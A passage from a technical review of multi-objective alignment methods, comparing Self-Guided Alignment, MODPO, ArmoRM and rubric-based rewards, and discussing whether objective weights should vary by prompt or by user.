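| Self-Guided Alignment, DPO version | 58.4% | 52.2% | 55.6% |

The DPO version beat MODPO by 10 points on UltraFeedback and by much less on the other two datasets. On HelpSteer2 it led by one point overall, but it won with all three Llama models and lost with all three Qwen models. The fine-tuning version beat MODPO only on HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues did not include a comparison with ordinary DPO, which has no scores in the prompt, so the table cannot show how much of the DPO version's success comes from DPO itself.

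The DPO version also led on general chat, where GPT-4o judged two of the models. With Llama-3.1-8B, it won 30.4% of Arena-Hard comparisons, against 26.1% for MODPO. With Qwen3-8B, it won 44.5%, against 40.7% for MODPO.

Three of the baselines, Rewards-in-Context, CPO and MODPO, need someone to supply weights or scores. Wang and colleagues say they used the official implementations with the recommended settings, but do not report which values they gave the baselines. The choice could greatly affect the results. When they replaced Self-Guided Alignment's predictions with the same score for every objective, its win rate on HelpSteer2 with Qwen3-4B ranged from 34.0% to 48.4%, depending only on the score they entered.

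The balance between objectives also differs greatly between the two methods, which the averages don't show. On HH-RLHF, the DPO version won 80% of comparisons on helpfulness but only 37% on harmlessness, averaged over the six models. Plain fine-tuning won 28% on helpfulness and 61% on harmlessness. If harmlessness had more than about 68% of the total weight, plain fine-tuning would have the higher weighted average.

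Wang and colleagues' method assumes that the right balance between objectives changes from prompt to prompt. But they weight the two objectives equally on every prompt, both when selecting the answers to learn from and when testing the results. A method could do very well on such a test by learning one fixed balance that suits the equal average, without learning how prompts differ.

### What the predictions add

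Wang and colleagues' test with manually entered scores gives a better idea of what the predictions contribute. They ran the fine-tuning version with five kinds of input, four of which appear below next to plain fine-tuning. "Low" means 0.2 or 0.25 on every objective, "full" means 1.0, and "measured" means the scores of the chosen answer to that prompt.

| Model and dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Low | Full | Measured | Predicted |
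|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 45.2% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | 31.3% | 33.6% | 32.1% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HelpSteer2 | 39.7% | 47.1% | 54.8% | 53.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, HH-RLHF | 44.2% | 49.9% | 51.5% | 51.2% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, UltraFeedback | 32.4% | 38.8% | 42.1% | 41.7% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, HelpSteer2 | 34.7% | 34.0% | 48.4% | 47.4% | 53.2% |

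In five of the six rows, entering full marks for every prompt achieves about three-quarters or more of the gain over plain fine-tuning. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the training method, and much less from predicting different scores for different prompts. Prediction beat the best constant score by more than half a point only on HelpSteer2.

HelpSteer2 may be unusual because two of its five objectives are complexity and verbosity, and more of these is not always better. Giving every objective full marks means requesting the longest and most complicated answer possible. A constant with high scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but moderate scores for complexity and verbosity might do as well as the predictions. Wang and colleagues tried only constants with the same score for every objective, so they have not ruled this out.

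Giving the model predicted scores worked better than giving it the chosen answer's measured scores in five of the six rows. If the measured scores revealed the right balance for a prompt, they should have worked at least as well as the predictions. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to coarse annotations. This could explain the results on HelpSteer2, but the scores for HH-RLHF come from a reward model, and the predictions did better there too, though by less than a point.

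One of their examples suggests another explanation. For one HelpSteer2 prompt, the model predicted 0.91 for helpfulness and 0.92 for correctness, but the chosen answer had scored 0 and 0.25. The person who wrote the prompt presumably wanted a helpful, correct answer. The chosen answer was poor, but it was the better of the answers available. Its scores measure how well some earlier model did, not what the user wanted.

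Wang and colleagues suspect that their model defaults to high scores when a prompt lacks context. Many of its predictions were within 0.2 of the measured score, others were off by 0.3 to 0.5, and a few were off by more than 0.9. To show that the prompts made the accurate predictions possible, they would need to compare these errors with those from always predicting each objective's average.

### Earlier rules that depend on the prompt

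Developers varied the balance between objectives by prompt before either system existed. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and tagged prompts that might draw unsafe answers. It then trained Llama 2 on the safety score alone for tagged prompts and for any answer whose safety score fell below a threshold, and on the helpfulness score alone in all other cases.

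This rule puts all the weight on one objective or the other. People decided which prompts were risky, so nobody had to infer each objective's importance from the scores of preferred answers. The threshold also ensures that a dangerous answer to an untagged prompt earns no credit for being helpful, which prompt-based weights cannot do.

ArmoRM's gating network replaced such switches with graded weights. It learns from rejected answers as well as chosen ones, so it avoids the main fault in Preference Orchestrator's targets. Weights that ranked the rejected carpet advice first would produce a high loss, and training would correct them.

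Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. They compared it with ArmoRM's starting point, an ordinary reward model built on the same Llama-3 8B network.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
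| Earlier test sets | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

The gains on safety and reasoning fit the idea that different prompts call for different objectives. But unlike the ordinary model, ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings and corrected for verbosity. The comparison includes no version of ArmoRM with one fixed set of weights, so it is unclear how much the gating network contributed.

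### When fixed weights are enough

Wang and colleagues want safety to count for little on maths problems. Fixed weights already achieve much of this. If all the answers to a problem are equally safe, safety adds the same amount to each answer's total score, so the ranking depends only on the other objectives.

Risky prompts are a harder case, but better scores could remove the need for different weights there too. The locked door and the bomb seemed to need different weights because the reward model scored both sets of instructions 0.2 for harmlessness. Suppose a better model scored the bomb instructions −5 and left the other scores unchanged. The crossing point for the bomb would rise from 0.58 to 0.92. Any fixed weight on helpfulness between those two values would then produce instructions for the door and a refusal for the bomb.

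The right answer can therefore depend on the prompt while the weights stay the same. An adapter that adjusts the weights to the danger in a prompt may be compensating for reward models that fail to distinguish minor harm from catastrophic harm. An adapter may still be easier to build than a reward model that measures harm on a consistent scale, but the adapter's success would not show that people's priorities change with the prompt.

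### Rubrics written for a single prompt

Some recent training methods change the objectives themselves for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer, extend reinforcement learning to questions without a single checkable answer. A maths problem with a known solution is a special case in which the rubric has one criterion with all the weight.

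*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. A language model judges whether each criterion applies, and the reward is

(weights of desired criteria met + absolute weights of undesired criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights).

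A hypothetical rubric for the sunburn prompt gives 5 points for advising the person to cool the skin, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and −2 for recommending butter. An answer that covers only cooling gets (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7, and one that covers only when to see a doctor gets (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. If the rubric's author raised the doctor criterion to 8, the scores would be 0.47 and 0.67, and the second answer would score higher.

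The person setting the weights can tell from the prompt which topics a good answer should cover, but still has to decide how much each is worth. Programs can derive the criteria automatically. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes one that extracts a checklist from each instruction and another that collects criteria for each question from the web. Deriving the criteria automatically does not settle the trade-offs between them.

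Pan and colleagues give the example of the question "How can I get to campus?" One answer meets two criteria by naming two ways to travel and mentioning the cost. Another meets two different criteria by recommending a single option in at most 12 words. With 70% of the weight on the first pair of criteria, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and with 70% on the second pair, the scores are reversed. Nothing in the question indicates which weights its writer would choose.

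### People who disagree about the same prompt

Even a perfect interpretation of a prompt doesn't account for differences between the people who might send it. In Pan and colleagues' test on MultiPref, the rule without weights contradicted a person's overall preferences far more often when it used other people's judgements of each objective than when it used that person's own. The other raters had read the same prompt and answers, so they had more information than an adapter, which receives only the prompt.

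This is evidence against relying on other people's judgements, but it does not directly measure disagreement about weights. In each of these cases, the judgements favoured one answer without any conflict between objectives. People differed over how helpful, truthful or harmless the answers were. The result does not show how often two people who agree on those points would still weight the objectives differently.

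The study of heart transplants provides some evidence on weights, though not for chatbots, since its participants weighted the same six objectives quite differently.

When people disagree, the order of two terms in the adapter's training loss can change which users get the wrong answer. In the earlier example, where homeowners and landlords send the locked-door prompt in equal numbers, an ordinary average of their target weights gave everyone the locksmith answer. But Liu and colleagues write their KL loss with the adapter's output first and the target second, and the minimum of that loss is the softmax of the average scores. The two preferred answers score (0.9, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.9), which average (0.65, 0.55), so helpfulness gets a weight of 0.73 and everyone gets the instructions. With the two terms reversed, everyone would get the locksmith answer.

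Lee and colleagues start from the premise that different users want different trade-offs, while Liu and colleagues emphasise differences between prompts. Both can be true, and the practical question is which differences are larger. Suppose the right weight on helpfulness for person i and prompt p is

w = average + aₚ + bᵢ + e,

where aₚ depends on the prompt, bᵢ on the person and e on everything else, all independently of one another. The best system that sees only the prompt has an expected squared error of Var(b) + Var(e). The best system that knows only the person's usual weight has an error of Var(a) + Var(e). If the standard deviation is 0.3 between prompts and 0.2 between people, the prompt-based system does better, because 0.04 is less than 0.09. If the numbers are the other way round, asking people once and keeping their weights for every prompt does better.

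Researchers could estimate these quantities by having the same people compare answers to many prompts, with several people judging each pair. MultiPref already has four raters for each pair and many pairs for each rater. Researchers would need to use pairs on which the objectives conflict. They would also need to use each rater's own judgements on each objective, so that they don't mistake disagreement about the scores for disagreement about the weights.
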